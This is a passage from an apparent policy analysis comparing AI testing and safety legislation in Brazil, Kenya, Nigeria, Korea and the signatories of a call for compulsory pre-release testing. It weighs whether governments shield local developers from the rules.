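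On 3 December Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed a separate bill on competition in digital markets that exempts smaller firms from its special duties. The duties can apply only to companies that meet six conditions, including revenue of at least R$50 billion worldwide and R$5 billion in Brazil, according to Jornal do Brasil's *Câmara aprova projeto que cria regras para big techs e mercado digital* (2026). A similar test in the AI bill would exempt practically every Brazilian developer and still cover the largest American companies.

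Brazil's 18 binding provisions concern courts, elections and crime. One resolution requires courts to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. Another regulates people who distribute synthetic campaign material, but not the developers whose models generate it.

### Kenya and Nigeria

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill of February 2026 would require providers to assess the risks of their systems. It would also create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers and let a regulator accredit AI auditors. Nigeria's National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill also contains duties for providers and accredited auditors, and would require the responsible minister to report on compliance every year. As of 30 July 2026, both bills were in committee, according to Schwab and colleagues.

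The researchers count the Nigerian and Kenyan bills, along with Brazil's and Chile's, among the most demanding texts they found. They may be overstating this slightly. Their discussion section lists incident reporting duties for all four, but their findings record none for Nigeria or Chile, and only a promise in the national strategy for Kenya.

Foreign providers would have to do most of the testing, if the laws could reach them, but the requirement could also apply to local companies. A Nairobi start-up that adapts an American model for farmers might count as the provider of the new version, and would then need its own assessment. The risk looks greater in Nigeria, where the bill defines generative AI by what it produces and so puts a small chatbot made in Lagos in the same class as the strongest American model. A size threshold or a lighter duty for companies that only adapt models would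 solve most of this problem.

### Asking for tests abroad

At least eight of the twenty jurisdictions signed September's Call for Control, a request for compulsory testing before release. The table compares that request with the rules they had two months earlier.

| Signatory | Rules on testing models, 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Commission, Germany | Binding EU duty on developers of systemic-risk models |
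| Canada | A public institute evaluates models, and developers take part by agreement |
| Australia | Mostly guidance on the government's own use of AI |
| Singapore | Published test methods that nobody has to use |
| United Arab Emirates | Supervisory guidance for banks, and advisory principles |
| Kenya | A bill in committee |
| South Africa | None |

These governments have had only the ten weeks between late September and early December to close the gap, and a parliament can rarely pass a law that quickly. Some may also prefer a common international test, which would cost developers less than a separate test in each country.

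These countries by definition have no frontier developer of their own to regulate, which could be an innocent reason not to legislate, although Korea did so anyway. Lack of power over foreign developers is a weaker reason, because a country can set conditions for selling in its market, as the EU does. Korea already requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative.

A small market has less power over developers. If a developer earned $5 million a year in Kenya, it would probably accept a $1 million test but leave if the test cost $6 million. Kenya could keep the developer by accepting a report it had already written for the EU. That would require a law but very little money.

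The less flattering explanation is that governments want to regulate foreign companies but not their own. Schwab and colleagues note that the countries drafting the strictest duties tend to have small AI industries, while those with larger industries prefer voluntary methods. A Canadian expert told them that Canada avoids a general AI law because its priority is commercialisation. The Canadian government is also buying a stake in Cohere.

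Korean officials are open about this. In *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*, 박 (2026) quotes Bae's argument that a leading country slowing down is completely different from a country doing so while it is still catching up. The ministry's spending plans for 2027 are consistent with that argument, with more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion for safety and trust (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). Korean start-ups have also complained. Lim Jung-wook of the Startup Alliance asked, "why do we have to be the first to do this?" (The News International, *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*).

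Protection can't be the whole explanation, though. A government that only wanted to protect its own developers could pass a testing law with a threshold as high as the one in California's transparency law, which would cover OpenAI but not Cohere. Canada, Australia and Singapore have not passed such a law. They may fear that American companies would withdraw their models or that the US government would retaliate, either of which would hurt local businesses that depend on those models. South Africa has few developers to protect and still has no rules, which seems to reflect a lack of capacity more than protection. The link between small industries and strict drafts is also weak evidence, because it rests on four bills that have not become law. Chile's bill has stalled, and experts there said that academics, companies and civil society had all opposed it.

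Better evidence would come from how governments draft and apply their rules. Consultation records would show whether local developers asked for an exemption and whether ministers changed the text afterwards. If a government accepted foreign test reports at no extra cost but still refused to require them, weakness would be a poor explanation for the refusal. The obvious explanation would be that a government was protecting local developers if it passed a law and then investigated only foreign companies whose models were no more capable than local ones.

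Korea may provide the first real test. Its grace period can end in January 2027, but The Korea Herald reports that the government may extend it depending on international standards and market conditions. A general extension would reveal little about the government's motives, while raising the threshold just as a Korean developer was about to cross it would reveal much more.
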